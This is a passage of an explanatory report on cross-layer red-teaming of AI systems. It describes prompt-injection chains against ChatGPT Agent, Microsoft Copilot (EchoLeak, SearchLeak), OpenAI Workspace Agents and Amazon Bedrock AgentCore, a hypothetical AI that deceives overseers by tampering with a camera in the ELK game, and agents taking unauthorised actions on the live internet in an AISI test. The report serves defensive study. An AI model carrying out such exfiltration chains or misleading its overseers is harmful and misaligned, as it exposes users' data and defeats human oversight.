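Giving people different problems to solve doesn't guarantee independence either. A nuclear reactor can have two shutdown systems, one that monitors temperature and another that monitors pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, consider this a good way to make a reactor safer, but they expect the two systems to still tend to fail in the same emergencies, because some emergencies are difficult for both. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people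 have begun experimenting with many versions of one program again, now that language models write code cheaply. However, AI models may share blind spots, as the students did.

### Giving similar people different roles

An easy way to get different reviewers is to assign existing reviewers different roles. Basili, Green and colleagues tried this in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* with professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in November 1994 and 14 others in June 1995. The developers looked for planted defects in requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. On the first day they read in their usual way. Two days later, each read other documents as a designer, a tester or a user. Designers drafted a design while reading, testers wrote test cases and users wrote a manual. The researchers then simulated teams of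 three by pooling the defects that individuals had found.

In 1995, teams with one reader from each perspective found 62.4 per cent of the defects in two general documents, about a cash machine and a parking garage, while teams that read in the usual way found 48.2 per cent. On documents from NASA's field, the figures were 85.3 and 79.3 per cent. The gains in 1994 were smaller and not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

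These results are weaker evidence for mixing reviewers than they look. Everyone used the new technique second, after a day of practice, and no group kept reading in the usual way. Basili and colleagues also didn't compare mixed teams with teams in which all three readers had the same perspective. Individual readers also improved on the general documents in 1995, from 24.6 to 32.1 per cent. Three independent readers who each find 24.6 per cent of the defects would together find 57 per cent, and at 32.1 per cent each they would find 69 per cent. This calculation is rough, since real misses aren't independent, but the 12-point rise is most of the 14 points the teams gained. Better individual reading could therefore explain most of the result, whether or not readers with different perspectives found different defects.

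*Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested whether reviewers reading from different perspectives find different defects. Each of 30 Swedish students reviewed one of the two general documents from one of three perspectives. The study found no significant difference in which defects the three perspectives detected, and defects that were easy to find from one perspective tended to be easy to find from the others. However, the significance test was not very sensitive. In simulations, it reliably detected only gaps of 20 to 30 percentage points in the chance of finding a defect, which are large given that the average student found 25 per cent of the defects.

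Their published results for each defect allow a more direct check with the miss-probability model. On the parking garage document, two readers with the same perspective would together miss 62.3 per cent of the defects on average, compared with 62.1 per cent for two readers with different perspectives. On the cash machine document, the figures are 58.3 and 58.0 per cent, excluding one reader whose findings are missing from the table of defects. Although the students had different instructions, they were in effect all using the same method to find defects.

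Other replications disagree. Regnell and colleagues list two student experiments, in Kaiserslautern and Maryland, in which readers with perspectives found more defects than readers without guidance. They also list five experiments on a related technique that gives each reader certain classes of defect to look for. Two found a clear gain, two found none and one had mixed results. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) compared perspectives with a checklist in two groups of Brazilian students. Perspectives did better on one document in both groups, but the results for the other document conflicted, and in one group the checklist did better on one measure. *What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments and found no clear benefit for teams overall. Perspectives did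 better than unguided reading but worse than checklists, and there were strong signs of researcher bias.

A checklist also gives readers a definite task, but everyone gets the same one. If reading from a perspective works better than unguided reading but no better than a checklist, the most likely reason is that guidance helps and the particular perspective adds little. The railway students differed more deeply because they had separate training, and the testers could run the program while the checkers could read its code. A company that asks three model specialists to imagine being a hardware engineer, a web developer and an auditor will probably get a result closer to the Swedish one. To get the railway result, it would need people who know those layers and can examine them.

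### Where a red team departs from the model

The model assumes that whether A misses a particular fault has no effect on whether B misses it. This is reasonable for reviewers who never see each other's work, but attackers on a red team usually share notes. A software specialist who hears that the target model trusts anything labelled as a colleague's message will look for ways to forge the label. If sharing notes gives the mixed pair an even chance of spotting each combination in the earlier example, they miss 24.4 per cent instead of 34.4, the same improvement as hiring a third person to look for combinations.

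Sharing can also do harm. If the software specialist reads the first report and skips everything marked safe, the second review adds nothing, and the pair misses the same 55 per cent as one reviewer. Meetings do not always solve this. In at least three of the experiments that Regnell and colleagues survey, readers met to combine their lists, and the defects they lost cancelled out the new ones they found. However, those readers had all studied the same document, so they had less to tell one another than specialists in different layers would.

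Littlewood and colleagues also assume that each failure comes from a single fault. They suggest thinking of a fault as the set of inputs that stop failing after a repair. An exploit chain doesn't fit this description, because several different repairs would each stop the same attack. The numerical example avoids the difficulty by counting each combination as a separate fault, which is good enough for comparing reviewers. Counting this way is less useful for deciding what to fix, since one weak link may belong to many chains.

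Reliability engineers can weight each fault by how often ordinary use triggers it, as Littlewood and colleagues do in one version of their results. Those weights are wrong when someone is attacking the system. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the mistake about straight lines made one program fail on only 37 of the million random inputs. An engineer might reasonably leave such a fault until later, but an attacker who knew about it could send one of those 37 inputs every time. A red team would do better to weight each fault by the damage an attacker could do with it.

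The miss probabilities are the hardest numbers to get. The railway researchers could measure them because they knew where all sixteen faults were and had dozens of people look for each one. A company with a new design doesn't know its faults, which also makes it hard to estimate how many remain after a review. It can plant faults and count how many each specialist finds, but it can only plant faults somebody has already thought of, and few people will have thought of a combination that spans three layers.

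## How is an exercise run, step by step?

A cross-layer exercise begins when the proposer writes down a claim and ends when the attackers have retested the repairs. Most of the steps in between come from the flaw hypothesis method, in which testers guess where a system might be weak, check each guess, and look for other flaws of the same kind before anyone makes repairs. System Development Corporation, an American software company, developed the method in the early 1970s while attacking its clients' computers. Richard Linde described it in a 1975 paper, and his colleague Weissman (1995), who devised it, sets it out in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*. Lecture slides from UC Davis (2025) still include the same stages.

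Participants need to agree on the target and on what counts as a flaw. These agreements need particular care in a cross-layer exercise because they determine whether anyone looks outside the proposer's layer.

### The claim, its assumptions and the threat model

The office assistant's designers claimed that no outsider can get money out of the company by sending an email. The train fare attack does not disprove this claim as worded, because the outsider filled in a web form instead of sending an email. It is safer to start from the outcome that must not happen, which here is the company paying a false expense claim made by an outsider. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend the same starting point in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on their work at Microsoft.

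The proposer then lists the assumptions behind the claim, which is hard because people rarely notice what they take for granted. One aid is an argument by mathematical induction that, according to Weissman, lay at the heart of the US government's criteria for secure computers:

1. The system starts in a secure state.
2. It changes state only through a fixed set of operations.
3. Each of these operations turns a secure state into another secure state.
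4. Therefore every state the system can reach is secure.

Weissman used the three premises as places to look for flaws. For the office assistant, a secure state could be one in which no outsider's false claim is waiting for payment. The designers considered four operations: an outsider sends an email, a colleague sends an email, the assistant files a claim, and the finance department pays it. They tested at length whether outsiders' emails kept the system secure, which is part of premise 3. Premise 2 is false because the contact form also puts messages in the mailbox and is not one of the four operations. To check that premise, the designers would have had to ask the IT department what else can put a message there.

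The threat model comes last, and it must let the outsider use anything open to the public, not just email. Both sides should agree on this before the attack starts, or the proposer can dismiss an awkward result as out of scope. The person who causes the failure need not be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, such as a customer who requests a genuine refund through the contact form and receives it as a staff expense.

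### A map of the layers

Both sides then draw a map, starting from the forbidden outcome and noting what each step towards it relies on. For the train fare it would look like this:

| Step towards the payment | What the step relies on | Who looks after it |
|---|---|---|
| Finance pays a claim under £200 unchecked | Only staff can ask the assistant to file a claim | Finance department |
| The assistant files the claim | The label "colleague" is correct | Model team |
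| The application attaches the label | Only staff write from internal addresses | Application team |
| The mail server accepts the message as internal | Programs with internal addresses pass on only staff messages | IT department |
| The contact form sends the message | Visitors use the form only for enquiries | Marketing |

The table includes the right-hand column because faults tend to concentrate where one team's responsibility ends and another's begins. Weissman observed that organisations seldom make anyone responsible for an interface between two unlike parts, such as software and the people who operate it. Every team in this table relies on something that another team controls.

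The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, provides one ready-made map. It divides the work into the model, its implementation, the surrounding system, and behaviour in use, including that of people and agents. Such a list is useful for spotting missing rows, but no general list would include this company's contact form.

A map can also save work. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, by Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, describes how twelve students attacked their university's operating system, which served about 25,000 accounts. They found that the memory area recording each user's privileges also held the settings of the software that protected that area. A user who could change a particular bit there could switch off the protection and then take over the machine. After that, the students no longer needed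 to study what an intruder could do with control of the area, and looked for more ways to reach it. They also skipped the input and output code, traditionally a good place to attack, because anyone able to misuse it would already have full control. They came to regard working out these dependencies as the most important part of the study.

### Attackers, access and ground rules

The organiser assigns attackers to the layers that the proposer did not optimise. For the office assistant, these are the website, the mail system, the expenses tool and the finance department. The attackers spend less time on the model itself because the designers have already tested it heavily. The Michigan students worked in three groups, each assigned certain software components. This helped them learn the system, but Hebbard and colleagues advised later teams to regroup around the dependencies between components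 once these became clear, because weak spots were often at the interfaces. At the company, someone should follow a single request from the form to the payment.

The organiser must also choose how much access the attackers get. Weissman distinguishes closed-box testing, in which the team can only use the system from outside, from open-box testing, in which it can place its own programs inside. There are many levels in between. An attacker with only the company's public website might need weeks of trial claims to discover the £200 limit, while one with the finance department's rules can look it up. Extra access saves time but makes it harder to tell how long a real outsider would need.

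Attackers should work on a separate copy of the system, because live tests can delete files or crash machines. The copy of the office assistant would pay into a dummy bank account. Weissman also wanted the proposer to leave the copy unchanged during the test, so everyone knows which version the results apply to. The plan should set a stopping point, such as a time limit or a number of flaws found, though most tests ended when the money ran out.

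Containment matters even more when the attackers are AI agents. In 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

### Postulating and confirming flaws

The attackers read the documents, brainstorm, and write each suspected flaw on its own sheet. Weissman lists ten productive sources of suspected flaws. Some are features of the design, such as unclear descriptions, incomplete interfaces, departures from the stated policy, and controls that everything else depends on. Others are past flaws in similar systems, starting conditions that may not hold, odd behaviour peculiar to the system, its operators' habits, and the tools used to build it. The tenth is ordinary coding errors, though he considered these unpromising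 because there is no logic to where they occur.

Operators' habits can matter as much as the software. Weissman recounts an attack in which the intruder gave an operator a program that printed a picture of Santa Claus and his reindeer. The operator ran it with full system privileges, and the program secretly altered the operating system to let the intruder in.

The office assistant's sheets might include these:

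| Suspected flaw | Source of the suspicion | Likelihood | Damage on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the contact form get the label "colleague" | Interface between website and mail | High | Low |
| Nobody checks small claims that the assistant files | Operators' habits | High | Medium |
| A test account from development can still approve claims | Starting conditions | Low | High |
| A newsletter with hidden instructions gets a claim filed | Past flaws in similar systems | Low | Medium |
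| The expenses tool accepts the same receipt twice | Coding errors | Medium | Low |

The team ranks the sheets by how likely each suspected flaw is to exist, how much damage it could do and how much effort it would take to check. Weissman estimated that four people working for six months on a weakly protected system would write about 1,000 sheets, examine the 400 most promising and confirm 50 to 100 flaws, or between one in eight and one in four of those they examined.

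This ranking is risky in a cross-layer exercise because the about 600 sheets that go unexamined could easily include a flaw that does little damage on its own, like the one in the contact form. Weissman's teams reduced the problem by raising the priority of related sheets whenever they confirmed a flaw. A more direct remedy is to use the map and keep any suspicion that, if confirmed, would make an entry in its middle column false, however harmless the flaw looks. The contact form qualifies because the application team relies on internal mail coming only from staff.

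Most of the checking is desk work. A tester reads the code, settings or written procedures until the suspicion is clearly right or wrong, and can settle 10 to 20 sheets a month. Live tests take more work, so Weissman reserved them for flaws that are complicated or depend on timing. A live test should do no more than confirm the flaw. To check the contact form, the web specialist can type "hello" into it and see how the assistant labels the message. The auditor can ask the finance department what it does with small claims.

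Weissman objected to exercises in which the attackers must capture a hidden prize, because preparing a break-in takes time the team could spend finding more flaws. In the early 1980s, a secretive agency gave testers a week to reach a dummy file on a system it considered well protected. They controlled the operating system within an hour, and the agency was convinced and stopped the test. Weissman's objection holds for most single flaws, but a cross-layer team should still run its most important chains from end to end, since every link can pass its own check and the whole chain can still fail at a step nobody examined.

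### Joining flaws and finding their relatives

Weissman calls joining flaws "beading" because the tester strings them together. To find flaws that join, a team can write on each sheet what an attacker needs before using the flaw and what the attacker gains from it. To use the contact form, an attacker needs only a web browser, and gains a message labelled as a colleague's. With that message, the attacker can get the assistant to file a claim. If the claim is under £200, the finance department pays it. The team can then find the train fare attack by matching gains to needs, without special insight. Matching also leaves far fewer combinations to check, since 60 confirmed flaws can form 3,540 ordered pairs and more than 200,000 ordered triples.

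A classic case, which Weissman credits to Linde and a colleague, Phillips, combined three flaws that were harmless on their own. A debugging feature let users pause their own programs at a chosen point, where the system removed an instruction, stored it and later put it back. A hardware error meant that after a certain kind of failed copy, the processor held the address of the operating system's memory map instead of the user's data. A third flaw let a user's program regain control before a copy had finished. Together, these flaws made the system write the user's stored instruction over its own memory map, which gave the attackers control of the machine.

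The attackers then check whether similar flaws exist elsewhere in the system. At Michigan, a program could ask a system routine to store results at certain addresses, and the routine first checked that all the addresses belonged to the user. But the list of addresses was itself in the user's memory, so when the routine stored a result, it could overwrite an address it had already checked. The students found essentially the same flaw in several other routines. If the university had repaired only the first, an attacker could still have used the others to gain control.

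The application mistakenly treats an internal address as proof of who wrote a message, so the team also looks for other programs that, like the contact form, pass on outsiders' words from internal addresses. Examples include the job application page or a service that emails voicemail transcripts. The team records each one as a new suspicion on its own sheet.

### Ranking, repairing and retesting

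The team now ranks its findings again, this time by what an attacker can achieve by chaining them. The contact form moves from the bottom of the list to the top. Even a rough ranking should account for what a flaw contributes to the chains it belongs to.

The red team usually leaves repairs to others. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. The UC Davis slides list eliminating flaws as an optional last stage that testers usually skip. This division gives the attackers less reason to prefer flaws that are easy to fix, but it requires the product team to understand the whole chain of attack, including steps that involve other departments' work.

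The company can stop the attack at several points. Marketing could send the form's messages from an external address, which is easy but leaves the voicemail service open. The application team could label a message as a colleague's only if its sender had logged in as a member of staff, which closes the form, the voicemail service and any similar route. Finance could phone the supposed claimant, which also catches false claims from sources nobody has anticipated but takes staff time on every honest claim. The login check is the best first repair, and finance could also make calls for a random sample of claims.

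Weissman held that a repaired system needs to be tested again in full, because repairs can introduce flaws. Few companies will pay for that each time, so the attackers should at least repeat the original attack, try similar ones, confirm that honest claims still go through, and look for assumptions that the repair has changed. For example, if the form's messages now come from an external address, the spam filter may start discarding customers' enquiries. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* also ends its general procedure with a retest. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair, partly because repairs can create new risks.

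### Two newer schemes

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, organises the testing of AI systems into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the contents of each phase in July, when a draft was open for public comment. Microsoft's scheme is a set of headings for recording an attack: system, actor, tactics (with the techniques and procedures that carry them out), weakness and impact. They match the steps of a cross-layer exercise roughly as follows:

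| Step | Flaw hypothesis method | OWASP's eight phases | Microsoft's headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and threat model | Test plan | Planning | Actor, impact |
| Map of layers | Study of the system | Reconnaissance, attack surface mapping | System |
| Postulating and confirming flaws | Generation, confirmation | Exploitation | Tactics, weakness |
| Joining flaws | "Beading", part of generalisation | Persistence | Several weaknesses in one record |
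| Finding related flaws | Generalisation | No separate phase | No heading |
| Ranking, repair, retest | Elimination | Impact assessment, reporting, remediation | Impact, with repairs attached to weaknesses |

The persistence phase is a useful addition for AI agents. It covers whether an attack can outlast a single conversation by corrupting an agent's memory or tools, and whether the attacker can push the agent into actions it should not take. In the office assistant's case, a message through the form might add the guest speaker to the assistant's remembered list of trusted payees, so later claims might succeed even after the company had corrected the label.

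In the remediation phase, testers pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and add successful attacks to the automatic tests that run when developers change the software. Assumptions can stop being true after such a change, and the tests guard against this. If a web developer later moves the contact form back to an internal address, for example, a test fails that day. However, the tests contain only attacks that someone has already found, and a team could complete all eight phases without considering whether related flaws exist.

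The easiest way to judge Microsoft's headings is to fill them in. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a case similar to the office assistant, where a scammer uses prompt injection to make an email-summarising assistant display a malicious link. The weakness is that language models struggle to distinguish instructions from data. In the train fare example, the actor is an outsider, the tactics are to use a public form and make an ordinary request, and the impact is a false payment. The weaknesses are the form's address, the label and the missing check. A team that had written only "the AI assistant" under "system" would have excluded at least two of these weaknesses from the start.

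### Access in practice: OpenAI and the UK institute

The AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards shows how much difference access makes. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute began attacking the company's protections against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its team of experts in attacking AI and experts in biosecurity looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across a range of forbidden requests.

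OpenAI gave the institute five kinds of access that the public does not have:

- prototypes of the safeguards before their release;
- versions of the models with some of the guardrails removed;
- the internal policy on what counts as biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger;
- the ability to have some protections switched off during tests.

Switching off protections lets testers examine one barrier at a time. If a filter blocks 95 per cent of attacks, a team that makes 1,000 attempts against the complete system gets only 50 attempts at whatever lies behind the filter. With the filter off, it gets all 1,000. Seeing the monitor's reasoning also saves time, because testers do not have to work out from a series of refusals why it flagged a message.

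The institute attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between attacks. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for further tests based on the institute's findings. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

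Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they revealed configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. This is a simple example of a cross-layer finding, since further training cannot help a classifier catch content that never reaches it. The institute would probably have missed these faults if it had tested only the separate parts by delivering test content directly to each one.

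The same access made the institute's team unlike a real attacker. OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and the testers knew details of the safeguards' design that outsiders would have to guess. OpenAI says that malicious users would find some of the failures much harder to encounter. Towards the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI expects that its monitoring would lead to a ban before a real attacker finished. That is plausible, but the tests did not check it because bans were switched off. An attacker facing bans would also behave differently, perhaps by working more slowly or preparing the attack elsewhere.

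OpenAI reports the AI Security Institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, but gives no success rates from before and after. The institute confirms that it received non-public tools and details of the safeguards. A company that wants to know both where its design is weak and how exposed it is should run two tests. The first gives testers generous access so they can find the flaws. In the second, new attackers try to find and use those flaws with only what the threat model allows. For the office assistant, the second team would get the company's public website and whatever an outsider could learn about its expenses policy.

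Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a similar approach. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave the British institute and its American counterpart several early versions of the classifiers that guard its models. The testers found vulnerabilities before and after release. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in a summary that the findings led to changes in the system's architecture and narrower improvements to its filters.

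Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, after those repairs, the institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking. The jailbreak worked on every forbidden request OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Both results concern hacking, so they are not evidence that the biological safeguards had weakened again.

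### Playing the exercise on paper

Attackers can also start before anything has been built. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a game between a builder and a breaker that the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, uses to examine ideas for training AI. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a model that the method could produce and that would behave badly.

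Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many plans, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a few might produce a reassuring video by tampering with the camera. The AI's predictions would have to account for the tampering, so in some sense it would know the diamond was gone. The builder wants to train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions truthfully from what the AI knows.

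One round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the right answer, in the hope that it will also answer hard questions honestly.
2. The breaker supposes that the AI reasons with a detailed network of causes and probabilities, while people reason with a different network of their own.
3. The builder describes the reporter they hope to get, which translates the AI's conclusions into human terms.
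4. The breaker describes another reporter that the same training could produce. It works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder may object that the breaker's case is implausible.

In the easy cases people are always right, so the two reporters give identical answers and training gives the honest one no advantage. They differ only when the camera shows a diamond that isn't there and no person could tell. The honest reporter then answers that the diamond is gone, while the other answers that it is safe.

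The breaker wins this round. Christiano and colleagues accept that real AI models are messier than such a tidy network, but the case is possible, and they want a method that works even in the worst case. In the next round, the builder has a person operate the vault and try to fool the other people watching, then uses the operator's knowledge as the correct answer. A reporter that copies an ordinary viewer now fails in training. The breaker responds with a reporter that still thinks in human terms but reasons better than any viewer. It would see through every trick a human operator could devise, and so do well in training, but it could still miss tampering that humans cannot understand.

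This is also an attack from another layer, because the builder chooses the training data and method, while the breaker considers what might happen inside the resulting model. The game takes far fewer resources than an experiment because neither player has to train anything. To avoid disputes over borderline cases, the breaker wins only if the reporter's answer is plainly wrong and the model internally represents the correct one.

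Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, published after the report, states that the researchers had found such a counterexample to every training method they had thought of, and that these situations may or may not arise in practice. The game's main weakness is that a single possible failure defeats a proposal, however unlikely, so a method that loses the game might still work well in most real systems. A company choosing between two imperfect designs would also need to know which failures are likely.

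The office assistant's designers could have played a round before writing any code. They would propose the rule that mail from an internal address comes from a colleague. The breaker could suppose, without knowing about the contact form, that some program sends outsiders' words from an internal address. The designers would then have to show that no such program exists, and in looking for one they would find the form. A paper game would be much less likely to reveal a flaw like the one in the Multics hardware, which engineers introduced while modifying machines already in use.

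### How an exercise goes wrong

The easiest way to spoil an exercise is to limit its scope to the proposer's layer. If the company hires a red team to "attack the assistant with malicious emails", even an excellent team may never test the website. The Michigan students left out administrative procedures and any attempt to deceive staff. That was reasonable for a university course, but their conclusion that the system offered "excellent security" can apply only to its software. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a team which ignores the ordinary software around a model will probably miss important weaknesses. The order of work can also narrow the scope. A guide from Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, starts with individual prompts and then moves to attacks on the entire system. This is a sensible way to learn, but a team that spends its whole budget on prompts will never test the entire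 system.

Another mistake is to attack only after launch. Weissman found that flaws discovered late were expensive to fix, because a design change also meant revising specifications, code, documents and earlier evidence of security. Developers and customers also argued about who should pay. At the company, finance might already have reassigned the staff who used to check small claims. The paper game and the map need only a description of the design, so they can be done first. The finished product still needs testing, since the configuration faults at OpenAI would have been hard to find in a description.

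Finally, the owner may patch findings one at a time. If the designers taught the assistant to question requests for guest speakers' train fares, the next outsider would ask it to cover a hotel bill instead. Weissman called this a losing strategy because an attacker needs only one flaw that the owner hasn't fixed. Hebbard and colleagues were also pessimistic about "hole-patching", so they suggested spending more on detecting intrusions and recovering from them. Still, the university removed every flaw the students had reported, and Weissman accepted that most products improve through small repairs. The company should close the route through the contact form the day it learns of it, but keep the finding open until someone has also checked the job application page and the voicemail service.

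## What have cross-layer attacks found in real AI products?

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product in which a model uses a browser, a terminal and its user's online accounts. The testers found two software flaws that they thought were useless until they found an attack on the model that let them use the flaws. This is the clearest published example of a cross-layer attack on an AI product because the same people judged the flaws twice, first alone and then together with a weakness in another layer.

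### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published at the launch on 17 July 2025, describes several layers of defense against prompt injection. OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions planted in web pages and added automatic monitors and filters. The agent asked for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, and it paused on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also restricted what the terminal could download and switched off the agent's memory so that nobody could steal data from it.

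The model ignored planted instructions in 99.5 per cent of artificial test cases with a text browser, and in 95 per cent of cases based on earlier red teaming with a visual browser. It did worse when the instructions were meant to steal data, resisting 78 per cent of attacks when the data was already in the conversation and 67 per cent when the agent had to fetch it. OpenAI warned that these figures covered only the model's behaviour, not the full set of protections. Several cybersecurity organisations had also attacked the product with prompt injections during its development.

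CAISI's team included experts in computer security and AI agent security. The team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could let a skilled attacker remotely control the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

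CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws because the product's other security measures would block any attempt. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and got past several of the AI-based protections. The combined attack worked about half the time. The testers had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the vulnerabilities. They reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

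Accounts differ on who dismissed the flaws. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the mistake to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI, which took part in the work, attributes it to CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gives no technical details and refers readers to the companies' posts, so it doesn't settle the matter. The difference is important because a company's engineers have a reason to play down flaws in their own product. If OpenAI's version is right, the mistake was made by outside experts who had no such reason and were looking for flaws.

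OpenAI has not explained how the parts fitted together. The software flaws may have been reachable only from inside the agent's session, where an outsider could not normally act but a hijacked agent could.

The 50 per cent success rate also gives some indication of how easily the model could be hijacked. If every successful attack needed a successful hijacking, the hijacking worked at least half the time, compared with a third of the time in the worst category of OpenAI's tests. CAISI had designed its attack for this system, whereas OpenAI's figures came from fixed sets of cases. NIST lists the need for adaptive tests among the lessons of CAISI's experiments on agent hijacking. The attack may also have required the hijacked agent to do only something that looked harmless, which would be easier to bring about than open theft of data. Nobody has published the number of attempts, so the figure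 is only a rough guide.

OpenAI has not said what it changed either. One business day is enough time to repair two software flaws or update a filter, but hardly enough to make a model resist hijacking in general. The fix therefore probably broke this attack chain but left the model open to hijacking in another.

### Two leaks from Microsoft's assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and their company's files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, found that an outsider could steal some of this information by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak. The outsider needed no access to Copilot, only an employee who sometimes used it.

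Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past four barriers, one after another:

- A filter searched incoming text for orders addressed to an AI. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to its human reader, and the filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents and followed the request.
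- The request led Copilot to put confidential details into the address of a web link. A second filter removed outside links from answers, but it did not recognise one of the ways to write them.
- The employee still had to click the link. Aim Labs removed this obstacle by having Copilot present the address as that of an image, because the program that displays the answer loads images automatically.
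- That program refused to load images from unapproved sites. One approved site, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch any address it received, so it passed the request and the confidential details on to the attacker's server.

Each barrier had stopped an earlier version of the attack, but Aim Labs could work on the barriers one at a time. Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025, before the details became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

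Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft made two kinds of change. It began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside material, which breaks one step of the attack. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. These options come closer to addressing the cause, which Aim Labs saw as letting a stranger's email mix with privileged data, but they make Copilot less useful because employees often want to ask about emails from customers.

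A similar attack worked on Copilot a year later. *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June by Varonis, another security company, describes a link to Microsoft's search page with instructions hidden in the address. When an employee clicked it, Copilot treated the instructions as the employee's request, searched the mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned the answer into harmless text only after the answer was finished, and the browser loaded the image before then. The browser again allowed only approved sites, but one of them, this time Bing's image search, fetched the attacker's address.

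Varonis argues that the attack needed every step. Without the hidden instructions, the attacker could not have put an image into the answer. If the safeguard had acted sooner, it would have neutralised the image, and without Bing the browser would have blocked the request. Microsoft has patched this chain too. Its fix for EchoLeak had evidently not covered every approved site that fetches addresses on request. Varonis advises companies to look for such sites, because an attacker can use any of them to send data out.

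### Three attacks through ordinary software

Workspace Agents is an OpenAI product that lets employees build an agent by describing it in conversation. An employee normally chooses which apps the agent may use and which of its actions need approval, tests it, and then publishes it. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes how an attacker could do all of this through a link, because the builder carried out the link's instructions as soon as a logged-in employee opened it. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, an old kind of web attack in which a link makes the victim's browser send an unintended request. Such attacks usually cause a single unwanted action, but here the same instructions could also change security settings. Zenity's researchers had the builder create an agent with access to the employee's email, turn off the approval requirement, and set the agent to check for new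 orders from the attacker every five minutes. The attack required that the employee have access to Workspace Agents and at least one app already connected. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, but Zenity does not describe the fix.

Microsoft's red team found a vulnerability that did not involve the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an AI video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program that reads video files. A specially made file could cause the service to send requests from inside its own network, where it might reach resources closed to outsiders. This kind of weakness is called server-side request forgery, and the Teams and Bing services in the Copilot attacks had it too. The developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation also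 protects against similar flaws that nobody has found yet.

The same red team combined attacks on different layers in another operation. The testers first used prompt injections in a language for which models have little training data to learn which internal functions the application had. They then planted instructions that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not name the product or describe the fix, so the operation is hard to compare with the other cases.

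In October 2026, Zenity Labs published the most far-reaching case, AgentCorruption, an attack on Amazon's platform for running AI agents, Bedrock AgentCore. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that an attacker could send one chat message to a publicly available agent and get the agent's cloud credentials, which work like a temporary username and password. With these, the attacker could reach every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including its source code, private conversations and stored keys. *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (ClawBeat, 2026) describes two weaknesses behind the attack. The agent's web tool could reach an internal service that issues credentials, and those credentials came with a default set of permissions, called a role, that let one agent read, change and delete the others. The attacker could also alter another agent's long-term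 memory so that it stayed hijacked.

Cornelißen notes that only the opening chat message was new, and that cloud security teams have known about the rest for years. Amazon has made the first step harder since February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the default role between June and the end of September, but it does not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. That position is easier to defend for the default role alone, which customers can replace, than for the whole chain, which a stranger can start with only a chat window.

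### What the fixes removed

A fix can break one link of an attack chain, or it can remove the underlying condition that would otherwise let an attacker build another chain.

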